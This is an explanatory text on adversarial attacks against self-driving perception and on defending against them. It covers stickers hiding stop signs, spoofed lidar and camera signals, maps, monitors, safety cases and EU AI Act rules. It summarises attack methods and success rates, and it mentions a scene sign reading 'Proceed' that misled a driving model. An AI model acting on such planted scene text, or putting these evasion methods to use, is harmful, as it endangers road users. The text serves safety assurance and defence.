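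### False objects on which the sensors agree

Requiring two sensors to agree should stop most appearing attacks, because a picture of a pedestrian has no body for the lidar to measure. An attacker must then create matching evidence in both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes projecting an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting false signals into the lidar, so that both sensors detect a car or a pedestrian in the same place.

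In a simulation of the attack's outcome, image patches and matching lidar points were added to 400 recorded scenes. The detection network reported the false object in 342 of them (85.5%). This figure is the chance that the network accepts convincing false data once the data are inside the system, and it doesn't include the chance of getting them there. A real attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car, estimate how its camera and lidar are aligned, and synchronize the devices' signals to within tens of milliseconds.

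An attacker may not need to fool the camera. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the frustum attack, in which Hallyburton and colleagues spoofed only the lidar and compromised eight widely used perception algorithms, some of which also used a camera. A camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so false lidar points placed in line with a real car can seem to agree with the picture while putting the car at the wrong distance. The fusion rule should therefore check that both sensors agree on position, size and movement over time, as well as on the presence of a car.

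### Several models or several cameras

Running a second model on the same image needs no new hardware. It protects against mistakes that only one of the models makes, but a sticker changes the image that both models receive. The poster described earlier hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames and from Faster R-CNN in 40.2%. If these rates applied to the same frames, both models would have missed the sign in between 12.7% and 40.2% of them. The figure would be 29% if the failures were independent, but we can't tell from the two rates alone whether they were.

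Cao and colleagues used the toy car to measure transfer between their pairs of lidar and camera models. Objects designed for one pair fooled another about 75% of the time on average. They had two models of each kind, so most of the pairs they could compare shared either the lidar or the camera model, and transfer to a completely different pair may be lower. Even so, the pairs' failures were far from independent.

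An attacker who knows that there are two models doesn't have to rely on transfer. If the vehicle accepts a sign that either model reports, he can search for the sticker that does best against the harder of the two:

$$\max_{d \in S}\;\min_{j \in \{1,2\}} L_j(\theta_j,\, x+d,\, y)$$

Here L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two models. The set S of permitted stickers hasn't changed, so the attacker can't do better against the pair than against the stronger model alone. The benefit of the second model is how much worse he does, which the developer has to measure with stickers designed against both models. If the vehicle accepts a sign only when both models agree, the pair is easier to attack than either model alone, because the attacker only has to hide the sign from one of them.

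Extra cameras give a little more protection, since the sticker has to work from several angles at once. *SABER* (2025) reports that earlier studies found detectors generally more robust to patches when they combine camera views into one overhead picture or use several frames. Using several frames helps less when the earlier ones also show the altered object. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, BEVFormer missed the altered cone 71% of the time if its earlier frames showed a normal cone, and 86% if they showed the altered one. A sticker on a sign is there from the first frame, so the car has no earlier frames of the unaltered sign.

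### What a map adds

A sticker on a stop sign doesn't change the vehicle's map. If the vehicle stops whenever the map shows a stop sign or the camera detects one, an attacker has to defeat both, and putting a bag over the sign achieves no more than a sticker. Suppose the map lacks one stop sign in 200 and the stickers hide a sign from the camera on 90% of approaches. The vehicle would then miss the stop on 0.45% of approaches to a randomly chosen junction.

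An attacker can deliberately choose a junction where the council put up the sign last week. The map may not show the sign yet, in which case the failure rate goes back to 90%. The developer should therefore test the detector as if it had no map, at least for junctions that have recently changed.

Maps are less useful for rejecting detected signs. A vehicle that ignores any sign missing from its map would not respond to a false sign on a van, but it would also ignore a genuine temporary sign.

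The map also introduces new ways to fail. The car needs an accurate position to use it, and Khan and colleagues list false satellite-positioning signals among the known attacks. If the car's estimated position is 50 metres behind its true one, it will place the stop line 50 metres too far ahead. A faulty map update can affect the whole fleet at once. If the operator deletes signs that passing cars no longer detect, a sticker that prevents those cars from detecting a sign will eventually remove it from the map as well, and both channels will fail from a common cause. Requiring a person to confirm each deletion would prevent this.

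### Limiting the damage without trusting the model

A simplex architecture pairs a complex system, which drives well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex system drives, and decision logic hands control to the simple system before the vehicle reaches a state from which the simple system could not bring it to safety. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to faults in obstacle detection. For example, a safety channel could use lidar to check for anything solid in the vehicle's path, without recognising what it is.

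A missed stop sign is a harder case because nothing solid blocks the road. At 50 km/h, under the earlier braking assumptions, the safety channel has to act at least 26 metres before the line. At that point, a crossing car travelling at the same speed and due to reach the junction at the same moment is also about 26 metres from it, often hidden behind a building. The safety channel therefore can't wait until it detects a car. It could slow the vehicle at every mapped junction unless it has positive evidence of priority. The guarantee would then depend on the map, the vehicle's position and the brakes, so a sticker could not break it.

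Miao, Darir and Mitra, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, keep the camera's output but assume that it may be wrong by a learned amount. A perception contract M lists, for each true state x of the vehicle and its surroundings, the outputs that the perception system might give. When the system reports y, the method works backwards to every state that could have produced it:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{\,x : y \in M(x)\,\}$$

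It then drives as if the riskiest safe state in this set were true. If the camera reports a car 30 metres ahead and the set contains distances from 18 to 35 metres, the vehicle brakes for a car at 18.

Miao and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect. The true state must always lie in the set, a condition they call conformance. Any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

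Miao and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on cruise control with lane keeping, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car stayed safe in all 54, but with the real perception models it collided or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of those safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to violations of conformance. Nine of the 12 involved the same controller, out of three tested, so the choice of controller seems to affect how much harm a violation does.

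Conformance held for 91.2% of the test data. If violations were independent, ten consecutive observations would all conform only about 40% of the time. A single violation doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies once the true state is outside the set.

These tests included no attacks. The method learned its sets from drives in different weather, and an attacker would look for an error that the weather never produced. For example, stickers might make the detector report no sign. If the learned set for that report contains only roads without a stop sign, even the riskiest state in the set has no stop sign, and the vehicle drives on. The developer could add "a hidden stop sign ahead" to the set, but the vehicle would then prepare to stop wherever the camera reports nothing. A map makes this workable by limiting the precaution to junctions.

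The third assumption also fails for the stop-sign detector. Braking is right if there is a sign, but dangerous if there is none and another car is close behind. These hazards can't be ranked on a single scale of risk, so an attacker could use a false sign to make the cautious choice harmful. The simplex design has the same weakness if its only safe response is to brake hard.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

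Carmakers disagree about whether a self-driving car needs sensors other than cameras. Tesla is the best-known advocate of using cameras alone. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) describes Tesla's driving systems as intentionally leaving out lidar and radar. Much of the disagreement is about cost and ordinary accuracy, but each side also has a plausible argument about deliberate attacks.

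The first argument for using only cameras is that each extra sensor gives attackers another target. A car without lidar cannot be fooled by false lidar points, and if a car accepts an obstacle report from any one sensor, spoofing a single sensor is enough to create a false obstacle. Extra sensors may also protect less than they seem to, since DeepInteraction failed even with accurate lidar data. Finally, lidar and radar add little to reading road signs, traffic lights and lane markings, which are designed to be seen.

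One argument for using several sensors is that the cheapest attacks, such as stickers, posters and projected light, change only what a camera sees and leave an object's shape alone. The comparison by Cui and colleagues gives this argument some support. Altered colours defeated the camera-only detector 85% of the time and BEVFusion 23% of the time, even though the attacker was allowed to change colours five times as much against BEVFusion. The attacker had to make a shaped object to do better against BEVFusion. But the study tested only three research models and one traffic cone, and it didn't compare commercial cars that rely on cameras alone with those that use several sensors.

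Whether redundancy helps also depends on the object. A direct measurement of shape and distance helps with a pedestrian or a fallen load if the fusion rule lets it overrule the camera. It helps much less with a stop sign, where a camera-only car with a reliable map may be better protected than a car with lidar and no map.

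## How does a safety case justify the plan?

By now the developer of the stop-sign detector may have results from attack tests, a certificate, a monitor and a map of most stop junctions. Each of these supports a narrower claim than "the vehicle is acceptably safe". For example, a certificate for 32-pixel patches does not show what the car will do if someone uses a larger patch. A safety case explains how the separate pieces of evidence together support the broader claim, so that a reader who doubts it can find the step to challenge.

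### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and without it a safety case would not show why the evidence supports the claim.

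Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its main elements. The examples here are illustrative:

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The detector meets SR1 in fog |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller goals support a larger one | Argue separately over low, medium and high fog |
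| Solution | Points to evidence | Report on the fog tests |
| Context | Sets the conditions for a claim | UK roads, this camera, this version of the model |
| Assumption | States what the case takes as true | Synthetic fog looks like real fog to the camera |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | Why these fog levels cover the roads in question |

The result is a tree in which engineers split the top goal into smaller ones until a piece of evidence can support each of the lowest goals directly. A symbol marks any goal that nobody has supported yet. Engineers can also attach a separate argument to a link in the tree to explain why the evidence there is good enough.

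Teams often start from a pattern, which is a ready-made argument tree with blanks for the details of their system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument can be dangerous if it doesn't suit the new system. If a pattern has no place for attackers, safety cases built from it will tend to leave them out.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Each of its six stages has its own GSN pattern:

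| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which safety requirements apply to the component | SR1 to SR3 |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model | A minimum score, over a list of conditions |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | UK signs in rain, fog and glare |
| 4. Learning | Train several models, choose one and record why | The best balance of missed and false signs |
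| 5. Verification | Test the model on new data and prove what is provable | Tests and proofs for fog |
| 6. Deployment | Check the model on the real hardware and monitor it in use | The same tests on the car's computer |

Teams return to earlier stages when a result makes it necessary. According to Paterson and colleagues, this happened with a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use showed that the system could make a correct diagnosis but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers had not foreseen. The team then had to go back to its hazard analysis.

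In the stop-sign example, the software deployed on the car's computer has to be a lighter version that stores the weights less precisely. A certificate for the original weights does not automatically cover the compressed ones, and an attack that failed on the original may work on the compressed version. The team therefore has to repeat its tests on the version that will run in the car.

AMLAS requires evidence of robustness, but it defines robustness as good performance on inputs that resemble the training data without matching it. Under AMLAS, experts set the range of conditions to cover what the system is likely to meet in use. A sticker optimised against the detector is unlikely to be on any given sign, so a team could follow this instruction and leave such stickers out. Paterson and colleagues want testers to gather verification data with an "adversarial mindset", but their examples are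 hard natural conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

### The BSI argument, piece by piece

Hawkins applies the same kind of argument in the BSI use case. The BSI wording of SR2 is ambiguous, but Paterson and colleagues specify that the probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% per frame.

The argument first replaces SR1 to SR3 with a single score. Under MLR1, the first machine-learning requirement, the detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors, because a box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true one.

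A single score can hide a trade-off between requirements. A detector that makes no false reports and finds 90% of the signs, but never finds the other 10%, scores 0.90. It passes MLR1 but misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. Hawkins therefore asks for a justification that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. The safety case depends heavily on this justification, because the test results below it in the tree concern only the score.

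MLR2 requires the score to hold across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration (up to half the sign) and three of damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The original data consist of about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type, so they can't include every combination for every sign. Many combinations never occur, and the team fills some gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare, so the argument also depends on how realistic the synthetic images are.

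Verification concentrates on fog, in which the camera performs badly. DeepCert, a tool for testing and formal verification, represents fog as haze with a strength between 0 and 1. Haze can be modelled simply by moving every pixel a fraction of the way towards the same pale colour. Because one number describes the whole change, a verifier can cover every strength up to a limit instead of sampling a few. The chosen model's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5.

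Paterson and colleagues present the same plot as an illustrative example, and say the argument works only if the vehicle will normally meet haze below 0.5. They would verify the boxes' positions by another method. The stated aim is for the detector to see stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The score can't show whether it does until somebody measures how well drivers see the same signs.

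None of the six conditions in MLR2 involves an attacker. Good results on obscured signs don't support a claim about stickers, even if a sticker over a fifth of the sign counts as "obscuration" or "damage" because it hides less than half of it. The score averages over ordinary obstructions such as branches and dirt, whereas an attacker searches for the pattern that works best. In the attack on camera and lidar described earlier, random dents rarely hid an object, but optimised dents of about the same size nearly always did.

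### A branch for the attacker

The following illustrative branch, which is not from the BSI document, could fill the gap. Its top goal is that the risk to road users from attacks on stop-sign detection is acceptable. The context is the threat model, the operational design domain and the exact model version. For brevity, the evidence in the table mostly covers hiding attacks.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | One defeater |
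|---|---|---|
| **Routes:** the team has identified the ways to attack the camera system. | The threat model, a hazard analysis and a check against MITRE's catalogue | Someone published a new method after the check. |
| **Resistance:** the detector finds the sign in time despite stickers on up to a fifth of it. | Adaptive attacks on whole approaches; certified accuracy for stickers of that size | The attacks failed only because an image filter masked the gradients. |
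| **Containment:** if an attack gets past the detector, the vehicle notices or stops anyway. | Attacks on detector and monitor together; approaches with the sign covered | The attacker chooses a junction that is not yet on the map. |
| **Residual risk:** the remaining risk is acceptable. | Failure rates under attack, a limit with reasons, and a signed decision | The limit is an average over all junctions, but the attacker picks the most dangerous one. |

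Resistance will rarely hold for every sign, since even the best patch certificates described earlier left many images uncovered. Containment therefore has to cover successful attacks within the stated limits as well as attacks beyond them, such as larger stickers and new methods.

In the earlier example, the map lacks one stop sign in 200. If stickers within the limits hide the sign on 40% of approaches, the vehicle fails to stop on 0.2% of attacked approaches to a randomly chosen junction, but on 40% of those to a junction whose sign is missing from the map. The safety case should state both figures.

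Each claim needs separate goals for false signs, because evidence that the car stops at a covered sign doesn't show whether it brakes for a picture of one on a T-shirt.

The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, for example by repeating the attack with a method that gets around the filter. Another option is to narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies. For unmapped junctions, the developer could restrict the vehicle to roads with a recently checked map. If neither is possible, the doubt stays in the safety case and counts towards the residual risk.

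### Where to look for defeaters

People who build a safety case tend to look for support and overlook reasons for doubt. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search for doubts more systematic. They link several aviation incidents partly to flawed safety cases, citing the review into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 and added their own arguments about small drones, which gave them six safety arguments from ten papers.

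They sorted the defeaters into seven categories. Applied to the stop-sign detector, these might include:

| Category | Illustrative defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | No attack succeeded in our tests, so none can succeed. |
| Context | A dirty lens makes the detector easier to fool than it was in the tests. |
| Validity of evidence | The testers optimised their stickers for an older model. |
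| Requirements | MLR2 leaves out deliberate changes. |
| Structure | The backup model uses the same camera image. |
| Adversarial | Someone puts stickers on the sign. |
| Uncertainty | There is a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. |

The adversarial category has only one subtype, malicious intent, and the example is someone jamming a drone's radio link. Gohar and colleagues suggest adding existing taxonomies of attacks on computer vision, but don't do so in their study. A reviewer who looked for attacks only in the adversarial category would miss most of the problems in the table. The sample is also small, and nobody has yet tested whether the categories help reviewers find more defeaters.

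*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, gives four more specific questions about test results: whether the test could reveal the faults that matter, whether the measured quantity tracks performance in use, whether the samples represent real inputs, and whether the result can be extended to untested inputs.

Burton and colleagues asked these questions about a method that verifies a network's outputs in a small region around each of a set of images. The method is sound inside each region, but the results depend heavily on which images the team chooses. It was unclear how the size of the regions related to performance on the road, or how to extend the results to all inputs. They concluded that existing performance evidence for driving functions is of "only limited value" to a safety case.

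Their own experiment shows how to look for a defeater inside a model. They trained a network on pictures of pedestrians and found ten internal features that responded mainly to the lower body. These features were active for 80 to 85% of pedestrians in unmasked pictures, but only 5 to 25% when the researchers masked the lower body. Counting errors would not have revealed which parts of the body the network used. A similar analysis of the stop-sign detector could suggest where a sticker would do the most damage, and testers could start there.

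### What published cases offer

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The case includes all 34 documents and other artefacts that AMLAS prescribes. SMIRK assists a driver on rural roads, but only in a simulator, and its creators stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Developers can use the case as a model of structure and completeness, but its simulated evidence can't establish how a printed pattern would look to a real camera.

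How the driver and the system divide the work also changes the attack branch. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which describes an early design of SMIRK, points out that the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, whereas braking for nothing may cause a rear-end collision. A hiding attack leaves a driver who is still watching the road no worse off than in a car without SMIRK, so appearing attacks deserve more attention in such a system. A self-driving car has no driver to brake, so hiding attacks matter at least as much there.

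Newer patterns cover vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produce driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions from its user and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The paper applies both to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator, and considers situations such as junctions, overtaking and reversing.

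In these patterns, the danger comes from an unwise user instruction, such as reversing without checking for pedestrians. Yu and colleagues leave robustness to adversarial instructions for future work. A stranger's instructions can also reach the model through the camera, as when a sign reading "Proceed" misled a driving model in tests by Burbano and colleagues. A developer could support every goal about the user's instructions and still have no argument about such a sign. The case would need a separate goal that the model does not obey text in the scene unless the text is on a genuine traffic sign.

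### Does every claim need a probability?

Some safety engineers want a number for every claim. Burton and colleagues write a performance claim as a contract. If an input i satisfies the stated assumptions A, the output of the model M must meet a guarantee G with at least a target probability p₀. In the notation of conditional probability, this amounts to

$$P\big(M(i)\ \text{meets}\ G \;\big|\; i\ \text{satisfies}\ A\big) > p_0$$

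A claim in this form is easy to compare with a requirement. According to Paterson and colleagues, Dong and colleagues go further by using fault trees to derive failure probabilities for machine-learning components. A fault tree shows how component failures combine to cause an accident. The probabilities show which component contributes most to the risk and where more testing would help.

The objection is the one that applies to any failure rate weighted by past driving data: an attacker chooses the input. The alternative is a conditional claim about an image or approach x:

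$$\text{for every } d \in S,\quad M(x+d)\ \text{meets}\ G$$

This claim involves no prediction about what attackers will do, but it doesn't show how often an attack will occur or what happens outside S. A qualitative claim, such as that an attack would take an expert a month, is weaker still because it can't be combined with a failure rate.

Expressing confidence in numbers can create a different problem, which is false precision. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims in the attack branch. The probability that all four are true is about 81% if the doubts are independent, but could be anywhere from 80% to 95% if they are related. Because the 95% was a personal judgement, reporting 81.45% would be an example of the pseudo-precision that Gohar and colleagues list among the logical fallacies.

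Much of the dispute disappears if the developer keeps the frequency of attacks separate from what happens during one. Let n be the number of stop signs a car passes per hour, q the share of signs under attack, and v the share of attacked approaches on which the car fails to stop. Attacks then cause nqv missed stops per hour. Testers can estimate v for the attacks they have tried, but nobody can estimate q reliably in advance. The developer can instead calculate the largest q that keeps the risk within a limit L:

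$$q \le \frac{L}{n\,v}$$

Suppose L is one missed stop in a million hours and the car passes ten stop signs an hour. With v = 0.2%, as in the earlier illustration, the limit holds if attackers alter no more than one sign in 20,000. At unmapped junctions, where v is 40%, it holds only if they alter no more than one in four million. With one sign in a million under attack, the plan passes if attackers choose junctions at random and fails if they choose unmapped ones. A critic can therefore challenge the assumption about attackers without disputing the test results.

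This supports using probabilities for ordinary failures and conditional rates for attacks. Combining them into one figure for the whole safety case would hide an untested assumption about q.

### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a developer keeps reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than the improvement is worth. The standard rises as technology improves, because a defence that is too slow for a car this year may be fast enough later. Engineers apply ALARP only below an upper limit on tolerable risk, because a system can be too dangerous to use even after the developer has done everything practicable. For example, a vehicle may be too dangerous if the best available detector still misses one stop sign in 200.

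ALARP is hard to apply to attacks because the value of a defence depends on how many attacks occur. Measures that also prevent ordinary accidents are easier to justify. A map of stop junctions helps when stickers, snow or a fallen tree hides the sign, so it may be worth its cost even if nobody attacks. The benefit of training against stickers comes mainly from the attacks it prevents, and the training may make the detector worse at reading clean signs.

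Another approach is to compare the vehicle with a human driver. Paterson and colleagues suggest basing the permissible number of missed stop signs on the performance of a careful and competent driver. But a car can be safer than drivers on average and still be much more dangerous to people near stickered signs. Suppose drivers miss one stop sign in 1,000, with or without stickers, while the automated car misses one clean sign in 2,000 and 90% of stickered ones. If one sign in 10,000 has stickers, the car misses 0.059% of all signs and the drivers 0.1%, yet the car is 900 times as likely as a driver to miss a stickered sign.

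Comparing automated cars with human drivers is more informative when done separately for each kind of attack. Many human drivers also fail when a bag covers a road sign, so an automated car that handles this no worse than they do adds no new danger. A car does add a new danger if it misreads a sign because of stickers that would not mislead a human driver.

A fixed target limits the risk without reference to cost or human performance. It could be a maximum hourly failure rate, or a cap on how much a new technology may add to existing death rates. Such a target is clear, but applying it to attacks again requires assuming how often they occur. A conditional target, such as requiring the car to stop on at least 99% of attacked approaches, avoids this assumption. About 300 independent attacked approaches without a failure would support that target with 95% confidence, though only for the kind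 of attack tested.

A conditional target is the best starting point for the stop-sign detector because the developer can test it. In the illustration, the vehicle meets the 99% target at randomly chosen junctions, where it fails on 0.2% of attacked approaches, but falls far short of it at unmapped ones. Whatever the overall average, the developer should keep the vehicle away from unmapped junctions or find another way to make it stop there. Even where the vehicle meets the target, ALARP requires any further improvement that is worth its cost. The comparison with drivers helps identify entirely new dangers.

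Whoever accepts the remaining risk should record the reasons. The UK Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says a case should include the criteria for acceptance, their justification and any known deficiencies.

### Joining the safety and security arguments

Safety engineers usually start from hazards, and security engineers from possible attacks. SCSC allows either one case that covers several properties, including safety and security, or separate modules with different owners. One joint case makes gaps easier to see. Separate modules let each team keep its own methods and restrict access to sensitive evidence, such as a working design for an adversarial sticker.

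If the safety and security teams work separately, they have to connect their arguments at particular claims. For example, the safety team may assume that camera images reach the detector unaltered. The security team can make that claim a goal in its own case and support it with tests of the vehicle's ports and networks. If someone later finds a way to alter images through a remote update, the teams can trace which safety claims are no longer supported.

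The safety and security analyses have to inform each other because a security measure can create a hazard. A monitor that stops the car whenever it detects a possible attack may cause rear-end collisions. The security team might count the stop as a success, so the safety team has to assess the response as well as the attack.

### When a security fix changes an approved model

Suppose someone posts a sticker design online that defeats the detector. The security team wants to retrain the model within days, before people start using the design. But the safety case relies on tests of the old weights. Under AMLAS, the deployment stage applies to every update as well as the first release, so the retrained model needs new evidence.

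That evidence may be unfavourable. The hardened sign detector on the small ground robot described earlier had an average precision of about 0.81. A similar score here would not meet MLR1, which requires 0.90, even if the new model resisted the stickers perfectly.

Retesting also takes time. To show with 95% confidence that the new model misses at most 0.1% of clean signs, the team needs about 3,000 approaches without a miss. At 100 approaches a day, this takes 30 days, during which the fleet still has a known weakness. Releasing the new model immediately could be worse if it misses more clean signs, because cars pass far more clean signs than stickered ones.

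The developer can often reduce the danger sooner without changing the model. The operator could slow the cars near stop junctions, check that affected junctions are on the map and ask the road authority to clean the signs. These changes also need a safety check, but they leave the evidence about the detector intact. Meanwhile, the team can retrain the model and run the full set of tests. It will move faster if it has agreed in advance which tests a replacement must pass and who can approve temporary restrictions.

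This approach assumes that the developer controls when the model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems often depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. A vehicle developer who buys a detector would need a contract that lets them keep the approved version until they have tested its replacement.

Some designs call for routine model updates. Early plans for SMIRK included a later version that would retrain its networks every night and share the updates across the fleet. A 30-day test would finish weeks after the fleet had replaced the tested model. The safety case for such a system would have to rely on much faster tests or on protections outside the model.

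## What do law and standards require?

So far, the developer of the stop-sign detector has decided which attacks to test and how many failures to accept. Law and standards might settle some of these questions instead. The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples, but in an article that doesn't apply directly to cars. UN vehicle rules do apply to cars in many countries, but they mainly address hacking.

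### What Article 15(5) asks for

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many safety-related systems. Paragraph 5 requires these systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full text.

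This definition depends on the attacker's purpose, not the size of the change, so it covers both a large sticker and a faint change to every pixel. A bag over the sign is harder to classify because nobody designed it to fool a model. It may fit better under paragraph 4, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. That paragraph suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

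The phrase "third parties" could also leave a gap in paragraph 5. A hospital that altered its own scans to support an insurance claim would be authorised to use the system, so the paragraph might not cover the attack.

Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must decide what that means. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't specify whether to measure accuracy under attack. A provider could therefore declare only the accuracy on unaltered images, even if the model does much worse under attack.

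Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte) finds shortcomings in these provisions and argues that the legal terms need to be connected to machine-learning research. For example, an engineer can test "robust accuracy under a stated attack", but can't test "an appropriate level of robustness" until someone defines the level.

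### Which vision systems it reaches directly

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act. The system may have a use listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Or it may be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product has to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

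The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. The amended Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's draft guidelines as including lane-assistance systems, because their failure could cause harm. A stop-sign detector that controls the brakes would qualify for the same reason. A detector that only shows signs to the driver is a borderline case, because the Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

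Even if the stop-sign detector is high-risk, Article 15 doesn't apply to it directly. Annex I has two sections, and EU law on approving cars is in Section B. For Section B products, Article 2(2) applies only a short list of the Act's provisions, and Article 15 isn't on it. The position of different vision systems is:

| Vision system | Where it falls | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Face identification for police, or cameras that control road traffic | Annex III | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
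| Software that reads medical scans and needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops a factory machine when someone comes close | Annex I, Section B | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Stop-sign detector in a car | Annex I, Section B | Only through future vehicle rules, with no date |
| Camera-based landing aid in an airliner | Civil aviation law | Only through future aviation rules, with no date |

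A roadside camera that controls traffic lights may therefore have to meet Article 15 years before the camera in a car that obeys them.

The Omnibus also treats the indirect cases differently from each other. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B. However, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to machinery law that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For civil aviation, the Omnibus requires only that new rules on AI safety components take the Act's requirements into account. This duty extends to aviation more widely, although the aviation entry in Section B covers only unmanned aircraft.

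The duty for cars is similar. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to consider the Act's requirements whenever it adopts relevant vehicle rules. According to a recital, which explains the law's purpose without creating a duty, the sector laws are expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course". Meanwhile, EU countries may allow road tests to check whether Section B systems would meet Articles 8 to 15. The stop-sign detector could therefore be tested against Article 15 before any vehicle rule requires it to comply.

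### Late dates and older models

The dates in the table reflect a postponement. High-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for Annex I products. The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to late standards and to national authorities that weren't ready.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A scan reader first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market unchanged with no duty under Article 15. Retraining it to resist attacks might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once, which gives the manufacturer a reason not to retrain a vulnerable model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

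The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of that law also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars and medical devices, so this doesn't help the developer of the stop-sign detector.

### Will medical devices stay under the Act?

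Lawmakers disagreed about whether medical AI should follow the AI Act directly. According to MedTech Europe, an industry association, the European Parliament wanted to put all AI requirements into the laws for each sector, so that manufacturers would have a single route to compliance. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep parallel duties under the AI Act and medical device law, and its position prevailed in the Omnibus.

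The Commission may still remove some of the overlap. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that particular duties under the AI Act can be limited.

A separate proposal, meant to simplify medical device law and reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025), goes further. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that it would move medical devices to Section B, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission later adopts them for devices. The Council of the European Union reports that the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, Article 15 may never apply directly to software that reads scans. Manufacturers planning new devices therefore can't yet know which rules will apply.

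### The draft standard for evasion attacks

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft meant to support Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

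The draft starts with the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then turns to measures, tests and documentation. A separate clause on adversarial attacks and model evasion is organised by the same five verbs as the Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In the stop-sign example, training on stickers could help to prevent an attack, and a monitor could detect it. The vehicle could respond by slowing down, and the developer could resolve the weakness by retraining the model. The draft defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time, which would include a map of stop junctions.

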